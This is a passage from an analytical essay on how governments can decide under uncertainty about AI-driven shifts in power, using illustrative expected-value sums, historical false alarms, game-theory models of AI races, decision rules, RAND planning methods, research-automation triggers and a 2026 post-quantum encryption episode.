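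Suppose a rival has a 3% chance of gaining lasting dominance, which would cost a country 100 units. There is also a 2% chance of a war between great powers, which would cost it 150. (All these figures are invented.) A crash programme would halve the first probability, to 1.5%. But the rival would probably notice the programme and might attack before it was finished, so the chance of war rises to 3%. The net gain is

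0.015 × 100 − 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 − 1.5 = 0

and the government has spent its money for nothing. The next table shows how the answer changes if the chance of war turns out slightly different.

| Chance of war with the programme | Loss avoided through less risk of dominance | Loss added through more risk of war | Net gain before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 2.5% | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
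| 3% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3.5% | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

Whether the programme does good or harm depends on a difference of half a percentage point either way in the chance of war, and nobody can reliably tell a 2.5% chance from a 3.5% one.

The calculation is still useful because it replaces a vague worry with a numerical limit. In this example, the programme is worthwhile only if it adds at most one percentage point to the chance of war, and the limit is lower once the programme's cost is included. An official with no idea how likely war is can still ask the programme's supporters why they expect the increase to stay below that limit.

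Nobody can measure the probability of the war or of a rival's dominance, but unlike the mugger's promise, both dangers have some evidence behind them, so the government has to estimate both. Supporters already include the rival's dominance despite this uncertainty, so the uncertainty doesn't justify leaving out the war.

The two effects are also linked, because a rival has a strong reason to attack a programme it expects to succeed and no reason to attack one it thinks is hopeless. Making the programme more effective may therefore also make it more dangerous.

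### Three earlier alarms

Governments have acted on fears like these before. The outcome alone doesn't show whether they were right to act, since a sensible precaution can turn out to be unnecessary.

In the summer of 1939, Leo Szilard and two other refugee physicists persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about uranium. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) asked for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He thought a chain reaction might become possible and considered a powerful new bomb conceivable but "much less certain" (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He had little evidence about Germany except that its physicists were studying uranium and it had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized.

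The first response was also modest. Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, said he had set up a board, with the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy, to look into it. The Manhattan Project came after a British study had concluded that a bomb was feasible and the United States had entered the war.

Einstein was right about the physics, but Germany never built the bomb he feared. The online essay *Are you really in a race?* notes that Germany decided against such a project in 1942, and argues that the American sprint mainly sped up a dangerous technology. Einstein later called the letter "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

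The early decisions in the American atomic bomb project look reasonable. Setting up a board of officials cost almost nothing. By 1942, Germany was an enemy with excellent physicists, and American officials didn't know that German leaders had lost interest in a bomb. The decision to continue is more doubtful. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that there was no German bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because his reason for joining no longer applied. Few of his colleagues followed him. The war with Japan provided a new reason to continue, which needed its own expected-value calculation.

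Fears of a missile gap began more publicly, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A month later the Gaither committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Some official estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and Khrushchev encouraged such estimates by boasting about his missile factories. The United States accelerated its missile and submarine programmes, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

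The missile gap was in America's favour. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 not to build up its intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, with photographs from new spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which left Soviet leaders with a real gap to worry about. Many historians count that gap among their motives for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

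Putting missiles on submarines was a reasonable precaution while the size of the Soviet missile force was uncertain, because it would have made a surprise attack less attractive whatever that size was. The supposed missile gap is a poor justification for a huge missile force that the United States built mostly after learning the gap didn't exist. The satellites were probably the best purchase of the episode, since they showed the government how many missiles the Soviets actually had.

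The third case is the "one percent doctrine", named after a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind. In his account, Vice President Dick Cheney was discussing reports that Pakistani scientists had met al-Qaeda when he said, in November 2001, that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if this were certain.

Taken literally, the doctrine is inconsistent with expected-value reasoning. If the attack would do 100 units of harm, a 1% chance of it has an expected harm of 1 unit. Treating the attack as certain raises that to 100 and would justify a response that does 99 units of harm. The doctrine also undermines itself, because any war has more than a 1% chance of going disastrously wrong, and a government that treated that outcome as certain too would never start one.

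Suskind saw the same thinking behind the invasion of Iraq, but officials didn't present Iraq as a 1% threat. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed with the nuclear claim. Inspectors had given grounds for suspicion after the 1991 Gulf War, when they found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than foreign intelligence had realised. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of banned weapons. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis, and the branch of al-Qaeda that emerged during the occupation later became ISIS.

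This is the hardest of the three decisions to defend on the evidence available at the time. UN inspectors were back in Iraq, and less than two weeks before the invasion the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Waiting a few months would have done little harm and would have produced more information. The CIA had also told Congress that Saddam Hussein would probably be less restrained about terrorism against the United States if he thought an attack was inevitable, so officials had been warned that the war might increase the risk of terrorism it was supposed to reduce.

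Three cases are too few to establish how often alarms are false, especially when all three are famous false alarms. Governments also underestimate threats, as Washington did when it expected the first Soviet bomb later than it came.

### Fear without a capability

The aftermath of the missile gap was an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma. One state does something to make itself safer, this makes another state feel less safe, and the second state's reaction leaves the first worse off. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive preparations look just like offensive ones.

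AI does badly on the second test, because a model that finds software flaws can be used to repair or exploit them. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence, disagree about which is ahead, and go to war, each expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues also expect an arms race to start merely because the first state to reach superintelligence might be able to dominate the world.

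States can adopt riskier nuclear postures for the same reason, long before anyone can disarm them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the danger depends on how confident states are in their second-strike capability. A confident state has little reason to trust its nuclear forces to unproven AI. A state that fears losing a very fast war may adopt launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or pre-delegation, authorizing officers in advance to launch without further orders. Horowitz thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted by automation than the United States.

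Both postures leave less time to notice a mistake. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a malfunction. A state that had automated the assessment of warnings might have no officer in that role, or one who had learned to trust the system more than his own judgment.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes even more desperate measures. A country that feared drones would assassinate its leader could give more people the authority to launch. It could rig its missiles to fire automatically unless somebody cancelled the launch at regular intervals. A weak state could even threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile in place and rely on the fear of nuclear winter to protect it. Missile defences would be useless against that threat, but all these measures make an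 accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

If such changes double the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance over ten years rises from about 1% to about 2%. An increase of the same size, one percentage point, cancelled the benefit of the crash programme. This increase would also occur inside the rival's command system, where the government that caused it might never detect it.

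Horowitz gives reasons to expect less trouble than this. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, and the United States, China, Britain and France have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Faster detection of real launches might give leaders more time to think. He accepts that we have almost no evidence yet to settle the matter. His argument suggests looking first at the states that feel most vulnerable, which may not be the ones the crash programme was aimed at.

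### The attacker's sum

A state that is considering a disarming strike faces the same arithmetic. Let G be what it would gain from success, L what it would lose if the victim retaliated, and q the probability that the strike fails. Attacking is better than doing nothing only if

(1 − q)G > qL, which means q < G/(G + L)

If the gain is worth 10 units and retaliation would do 500 units of harm, again for illustration, attacking is worthwhile only if q, the chance of retaliation, is below 2%. Few leaders could be that sure of an unrehearsed plan, and Horowitz expects an attacker to hesitate.

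This assumes that doing nothing is safe. If the attacker expects to lose S units by waiting, the condition becomes

q < (G + S)/(G + L)

Suppose the weaker side believes its rival is about to become dominant and puts the cost of waiting, S, at 100. By the formula, it should now attack even if the chance of failure is as high as 21%. A strike that looked insane has become worth considering, even though the weapons haven't changed. This gives the stronger side a selfish reason to reassure the weaker one, because anything that lowers S makes a desperate attack less likely.

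Governments may also be tempted to attack a rival's AI programme to prevent a future shift in power. Rendall and colleagues doubt that they would go this far. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, hacking might not be enough to stop the programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

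### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, accept that states will be tempted to attack one another's AI projects, and they want to use that threat as a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, through cyberattacks or, if those failed, by striking its data centres. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the pause and states couldn't check that others were complying. They also reject a national project to gain sole control, because rivals would notice it and try to stop it.

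MAIM can work only if sole control of superintelligence would bring dominance and rivals realise this. Rivals must also be able to detect a dangerous project in time and disable it without starting a major war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible for now, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Their main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without human involvement. They say that in most projections this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

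AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states could see the danger clearly enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms matter too and are much harder to spot. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials by releasing a model that had needed far less hardware than its American rivals. A state might miss such an advance and act too late, or mistake a large cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack needlessly.

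False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is running a dangerous project. Intelligence agencies detect 90% of such projects, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when there is none. The chance that an alarm is real is then

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

so about two alarms in three would be false, and each might lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

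Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a second objection, that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in or is successfully sabotaged, so if sabotage works 70% of the time, ignoring the threat leaves a 30% chance of keeping the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and slows it down, so the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. This is plausible, although a state that expects to win everything may accept the expense and delay.

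They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence, and that clear warnings, inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce these dangers. That is a good argument for preferring MAIM to an unregulated race, but a much less persuasive one for preferring it to no race at all. Their comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme is also seriously flawed, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to fire back.

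### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will stop only under the threat of force. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest may sometimes be enough.

The model has two states, each of which chooses once whether to race or to pause, which means slowing down for maximum safety. A state that pauses can still win, but racing is faster. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both get −C. The chance of losing control is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. With little uncertainty about the technology, two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, and a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time.

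Suppose losing the race is worth nothing (W = 1) and losing control is five times as bad as winning is good (C = 5). The model's formulas then give each state these expected payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **State races** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Pausing is much better than racing if the rival pauses, but slightly worse if the rival races. There are therefore two stable outcomes, both sides pausing and both racing, and which one happens depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues call this situation the Trust world.

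The other possibilities depend mostly on C. For the same two equal states, each does better by racing if C is below about 1.6 and by pausing if C is above about 8.9, regardless of what the other does. A less decisive victory makes pausing easier. With W at 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Unequal states can make different choices. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to risk disaster. The follower races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A large lead therefore makes the leader more careful, but the follower's racing still risks disaster.

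The model refutes the claim that self-interest always favours racing. It doesn't show that governments are in a position where pausing pays, and the 15% matters a great deal. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which a large share of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. A sceptical government might put the risk at 1%. If racing still gave the same advantage in speed, C would have to be about 38, instead of 1.6, before two equal states could agree to pause and neither gain by cheating. (The model avoids this by assuming that a safer race is also a slower one.)

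The model leaves out war, sabotage and the problem of checking whether the other side has really paused. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states choose repeatedly, have more than two options and may not know how far ahead they are. They also expect that adding countries would make a stable pause less likely. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

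They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and cite an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Public worry about AI has grown, but C in the model is the cost of losing control that leaders act on, and it can fall after an election.

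### Whether there is a race at all

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think the United States should worry more about starting a race than about winning one. They see three dangers in racing: losing to the rival, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. The crash-programme example omits the third. In the more favourable case, where the chance of war rises only to 2.5%, the programme gains 0.75 units. If the hurry also raises the chance of losing control by half a percentage point, and losing control would mean a loss of 200 units, the expected gain falls by 1 unit, leaving a net expected loss of 0.25 units.

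This depends on the assumption that racing makes AI less safe. Aschenbrenner argues the reverse, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might not choose to do so, that China might attack before the lead was secure, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. The first reply is the strongest, because a lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and people who won a race by hurrying may not be.

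Their most important claim is that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements don't suggest a sprint. Even the US government has been inconsistent, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. If they are right, an American crash programme meant to beat China could cause China to start racing.

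Some people would rather put effort into safety research and share the results, as the United States did during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country does not benefit if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so it can gain from sharing this research even if the rival gives nothing back.

The evidence about China is the weak point, because a government that was racing in secret would also avoid talking about it in public. Roussel and colleagues report that the head of Alibaba announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion, though a company's ambitions aren't necessarily its government's. Rendall and colleagues also give no probabilities for their three dangers, so they show that racing has dangers its supporters leave out, but not that these outweigh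 the benefits. They concede that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which limits how long any restraint could last.

The expected-value calculation can include the disagreement about whether China is already racing. Suppose the crash programme is worth 3 units if China is racing, and does 2 units of harm if it isn't, because China would then start. The programme is worthwhile only if the chance that China is racing is above 40%. In 1961, analysts could use satellite photographs to answer the equivalent question about Soviet missiles. Satellites can also photograph Chinese data centres, but the photographs don't show what the computers inside are being trained to do.

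## Choosing when no probability is agreed

A minister who can't tell whether the chance that China is racing is 10% or 70% still has to decide whether to fund the crash programme. Since the 1940s, decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without any probability. These rules often lead to different decisions, and each gives strange results in some cases, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of probability.

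### Four rules and one table

The table gives invented losses for three responses to a possible threat. Each figure includes the cost of the response and any harm it causes. "Prepare" might mean testing AI systems and hiding missile launchers better.

| Response | Threat is real | Threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 40 | 2 |
| Crash programme | 30 | 20 |

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst loss is smallest. The worst losses here are 100, 40 and 30, so his rule selects the crash programme. It would do the same if everyone agreed that the threat had one chance in a billion of being real, because only the size of the worst loss counts. The answer also depends on which scenarios are on the list. If someone adds one in which the threat isn't real but the crash programme provokes a war, with a loss of 120 units, the crash programme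 has the largest worst loss and the rule selects preparing instead.

Another rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best choice in each scenario and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested it in 1951. If the threat is real, the best choice loses 30 units, while a government that only prepared would lose 40, a shortfall of 10.

| Response | Regret if real | Regret if not real | Largest regret |
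|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Prepare | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Preparing wins easily. The weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose an adviser adds a preventive attack to the list, with a loss of 5 units if the threat is real and 60 if it isn't. The attack's largest regret is 60, so the rule rejects it. But the lowest available loss against a real threat is now 5 instead of 30, which raises the largest regret to 35 for preparing and 25 for the crash programme. The rule now selects the crash programme, so an official who wanted that programme could get it by adding the attack to the list.

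A third approach is to treat the scenarios as equally likely. At 50% each, the expected losses are 50, 21 and 25, so preparing is again the best choice. But the result depends on what the planners count as one scenario. If they list three ways for the threat to be real and one way for it not to be, the threat gets a probability of 75% and the crash programme has the lowest expected loss.

Expected loss needs a probability, but sometimes only a rough one. If p is the chance that the threat is real, the expected losses are

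- ignore: 100p
- prepare: 40p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 38p
- crash programme: 30p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 10p

Preparing is better than ignoring the threat when the threat's probability, p, is above 2/62, or about 3%, and better than the crash programme when p is below 18/28, or about 64%. Two officials who put the threat at 5% and 60% would therefore both favour preparing, so they don't need to agree on a probability to make this decision.

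They might do better to argue about the estimate that preparing would leave a loss of 40 units if the threat is real. If the loss would be 60 units instead, the highest probability at which preparing is the best choice falls from 64% to about 38%, and the official who puts the probability of the threat at 60% should prefer the crash programme.

In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor compared the main rules and proved that none could meet every requirement on a list of reasonable-looking ones. Nobody has since found a way around this, so a government that cites one of these rules is also choosing which odd result to accept.

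### When the probability is a range

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than thirty balls are black. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than thirty are black. No single probability fits both choices. These people seem to be avoiding bets whose odds they don't know.

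One response is to call this a mistake. Another is to allow imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single numbers. An official might say only that the chance of the threat is between 0.1% and 20%.

The best-known rule for ranges of probabilities, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, is to choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. All three options have their largest expected loss at a probability of 20%, where preparing loses 9.6 units, the crash programme 22 and the remaining option 20. Preparing is therefore the best option under this rule, and the crash programme, which is best under Wald's rule, is the worst.

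The result depends entirely on the top of the range. An official who is sure the probability is between 19% and 20% gets the same answer as one who thinks it could be anywhere from near zero to 20%. If a single adviser persuades the government to raise the top of the range to 70%, the choice switches to the crash programme, by 27 units to 28.6.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different objection. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same event, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But if you can only place the event's probability between 10% and 80%, the worst-case expected loss is $5 on the first bet and $7.50 on the second, so applying the rule to each bet separately would lead you to turn down both. A defence ministry that judges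 its programmes one at a time could likewise reject two programmes that together guarantee a benefit.

A more modest rule keeps every option that is best for some probability in the range. For a range of 0.1% to 20%, it excludes the crash programme, which is the most expensive option, but doesn't decide between ignoring the threat and preparing for it. People can apply the rule without agreeing on a single probability.

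### What precaution adds

Governments often appeal to the precautionary principle instead. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version rules out a bad excuse for doing nothing but gives little guidance on how much to do. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids everything, since doing nothing is risky too. This problem is serious here because a crash programme might start a war and a pause might let a rival win, so supporters of each can use the principle against the other.

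The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version of the rule of minimising the worst loss. He would apply it only if there are no reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end unacceptably. Suppose a country could survive a loss of 40 units but not one of 100. It has good reason not to ignore the threat, but no reason to insist on the crash programme, since a loss of 40 is acceptable. Gardiner's third condition causes trouble if the crash programme can also end in a catastrophe, because there may then be no fully cautious option to choose.

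### Testing a plan against many futures

All these rules start with a finished table. Two methods from RAND concentrate on improving the options in it.

Robust decision making reverses the usual order of "predict, then act". Analysts test candidate strategies in hundreds of plausible futures to find where they fail, as *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes. Mengesha argues that predicting first tends to end either in gridlock over assumptions or in plans that fail when the forecast is wrong.

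Robert Lempert and David Groves of RAND published a well-documented application in 2010. They worked with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California that already had a long-term plan but didn't know how climate change would affect it. The method has four main steps:

1. List the goals, the possible measures and the uncertain factors, and build a model that connects them. Here the model estimated the costs of supplying water and of running short.
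2. Run the existing plan through a large number of futures without assigning probabilities to them.
3. Collect the futures in which the plan does badly and look for what they have in common. The agency's plan was in trouble if rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected and less rain soaked into the groundwater.
4. Redesign the plan to cope with those conditions, and run it again.

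Lempert and Groves found that the plan did badly in far fewer futures if the agency expanded groundwater storage and recycling sooner, kept monitoring its supplies, and added measures when needed.

That result is useful, but the share of futures in which a plan fails isn't the probability that it will fail. The futures weren't equally likely, and the share would have changed if the analysts had included more very dry ones. The method also needs a broadly accepted model. Hydrologists have one for groundwater, but nobody has one for how Beijing would react to an American crash programme, and running a bad model many times doesn't correct its errors. The third step is probably the most useful for shifts in power, because it is easier to work out what would have to be true for a plan to fail than how likely it is to fail.

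Assumption-based planning addresses that question without a computer model. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many of the army's assumptions were about to become outdated. The steps below use a made-up example, a plan to rely on missile submarines until the 2040s.

- **Find the assumptions that the plan depends on.** One is that rivals can't track the submarines.
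- **Ask which of them could fail during the plan's lifetime.** This one could, if AI made underwater drones and radar satellites much cheaper.
- **Choose signposts**, which are events that would warn of the failure. A satellite that followed a submarine trying to hide would be one.
- **Take shaping actions** to keep the assumption true, such as making the submarines quieter.
- **Take hedging actions** in case it fails anyway, such as building more mobile launchers.

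No step requires a probability, but the second still involves some judgment of likelihood. Almost any assumption "could" fail by the 2040s, and planners who hedged against every failure would run out of money. They have to drop the failures they consider too unlikely, and they may do it without saying so.

### RAND's case for preparing early

In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues apply this kind of thinking to AGI. The case for preparing early is that being unprepared could do far more harm than preparing too soon. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and a government isn't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and its country may fall behind better-organised rivals. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared early has spent money too soon on skilled staff and on ways to test and monitor AI, all of which are useful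 anyway.

The case against is that preparation can do harm. Badly designed rules can favour big companies over start-ups, concentrate power in a few laboratories by obstructing open-source work, and hold back AI tools that would help defenders. In terms of the table, the disagreement is over whether preparing for a false alarm loses 2 units or 15. If the loss is 15, preparing is better than ignoring the threat only if the threat's probability is above 20%.

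Sarma and colleagues conclude that the right time to act depends on the policy. Security measures should take effect as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, and planning for them should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, although governments need years to build the systems that would deliver it.

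Large language models did the primary drafting of the report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Most of the arguments are sensible, but this drafting process is a reason to judge them on their merits and not to count the report as another independent expert opinion.

The report's summary recommends concrete triggers. If AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems had substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, planners would have to revise any assumption that AGI is far away. A later chapter warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to challenge it for years, and policy hardly changed. The two passages are compatible if a trigger only starts a review, but those earlier milestones suggest that a review is easy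 to ignore.

Mengesha offers a partial remedy. Laboratories, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans in advance with a public authority, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Companies that failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a bond. People who can't agree on a probability can still do this, because each only has to say what they would do if a certain thing happened. He admits that companies have reasons to resist, since vague commitments are more useful to them in negotiations. Badly set triggers also do damage, because false alarms destroy trust and missed alarms let harm build up.

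### Is half of AI research automated yet?

The 50% trigger already looks close. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) succeed at research work without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

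The 46% figure covers only the work that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't measure the share of all research that the agents automated. If, for illustration, researchers hand over 40% of their work and the agents finish 46% of that, the agents have automated about 18% of the total. The success rate can also rise when researchers get better at picking suitable tasks, and OpenAI itself warned that this may explain part of the increase, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

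The tasks also differ in importance. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they also completed 69% of communication tasks and 43% of work on research infrastructure. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on the first training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. This change may matter more than the rise from 23% to 46%, though the evidence for it is a few people's recollections.

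Even if agents really automated half the work, the effect could be limited. If they did that half instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go twice as fast at most. In a September report of the same name, OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many bottlenecks. The company also said its agents could handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which is less than RAND's figure of several weeks.

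OpenAI hasn't clearly met either trigger, but the trend is steep enough that a government should already know what it will do when somebody does. It should also decide how to measure the 50%. A good test would be to take the agents away from a random half of the research teams for a month and measure how much those teams slow down, although no company in a race will be eager to do this.

### What it is worth to know more

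Signposts and triggers are useful only if they change a decision in time. Suppose the government settles on a 20% chance that the threat in the first table is real. Preparing then has an expected loss of 9.6 units. If the government could learn the truth first, it would run the crash programme against a real threat and do nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 30, or 6 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 3.6 units.

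A realistic test is worth much less. Suppose it detects a real threat 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. After an alarm, the probability of a real threat is 67%, just above the level at which the crash programme becomes the best choice, so the government switches to an option that is only slightly better. Without an alarm, the probability is 5% and preparing is still best, so the government doesn't switch. Even a test this accurate is therefore worth only 0.16 units.

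The government could also wait. Suppose it will learn in a year, at no expense, whether the threat is real. If the threat isn't real (an 80% chance), waiting loses nothing. Waiting beats preparing now only if a late response to a real threat would hold the loss below 48 units, because 0.2 × 48 equals the 9.6 units that preparing now is expected to lose. Waiting might pass this test for a threat that gives years of warning, but it would not for one that requires a new class of submarines.

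In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible step, such as building on wild land, needs a larger expected benefit to justify it if better information is on the way. This is a reason to keep options open. People often cite it as an argument for delay, but delay sometimes removes options.

### Changing the locks in December 2026

Encryption is a good example, because spies can steal a secret years before they can read it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which spies collect encrypted messages and store them until they can decrypt them.

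The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the resulting deadline in a simple formula. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to switch to safer encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the old kind. There is a problem if

x + y > z

If secrets must stay safe for ten years and switching to new encryption takes four, a government that starts switching only ten years before the old encryption is broken has started too late. To decide whether to start now, it only has to judge whether it can safely rule out a break within the next fourteen years, without predicting when the break will come.

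Governments had begun such a switch well before the events of December 2026. Their main worry was quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption, and the replacement is called post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for US national security systems already had to meet the new standards from 1 January 2027, and that a presidential order had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. (Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* still gives 2035 as the final date, with earlier ones for the most important systems.)

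In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the new US post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both still brought forward their switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

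Three days earlier, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other US bodies had issued a statement that also described no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for a quick upgrade. Eight technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). By contrast, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Britain's cyber agency called the discovery new and valid but kept the existing timetable, under which the most important systems must switch by the end of 2030, adding only that the deadlines "aren't optional".

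None of these bodies published a probability or named the affected algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that this leaves the public and policymakers with "analysis and breadcrumbs". He is right that outsiders can't check the claim, but most of them don't need to, because they were already supposed to take the recommended action. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption and still advised businesses to move quickly.

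Delaying the move to post-quantum encryption can cost money even if nobody ever breaks existing encryption, because unprotected machines bought today may need replacing later. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the agency's warning that some hardware is difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

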